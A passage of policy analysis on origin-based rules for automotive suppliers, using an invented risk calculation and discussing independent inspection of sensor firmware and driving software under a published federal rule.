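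Origin rules can still reduce the risk. In an invented example, a carmaker has five suppliers, two of them Chinese, and the chance of a malicious change is 1% at each Chinese supplier and 0.2% at each of the others. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised is about 2.6%. Replacing the two Chinese suppliers with suppliers at 0.2% lowers it to about 1.0%. That remaining risk comes from insiders and outside attackers, and only better security or inspection would lower it. If Chinese suppliers are no riskier than the rest, replacing them has no benefit.

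Choosing suppliers by country of origin makes more sense when buyers cannot inspect what they buy. A carmaker without the source code for a sensor's firmware can verify little about that firmware. If a government can legally force the supplier to cooperate and stay silent, avoiding that supplier is a sensible precaution.

An independent laboratory could review the source code under a confidentiality agreement and check it against the firmware on delivered sensors, without revealing the sensor maker's secrets to the carmaker. The rule, as published in the eCFR, already allows the bureau to require outside assessments as a condition of a specific authorisation. A carmaker that applied to use Chinese driving software might therefore have to submit it to closer inspection than the rule requires for any American LiDAR.
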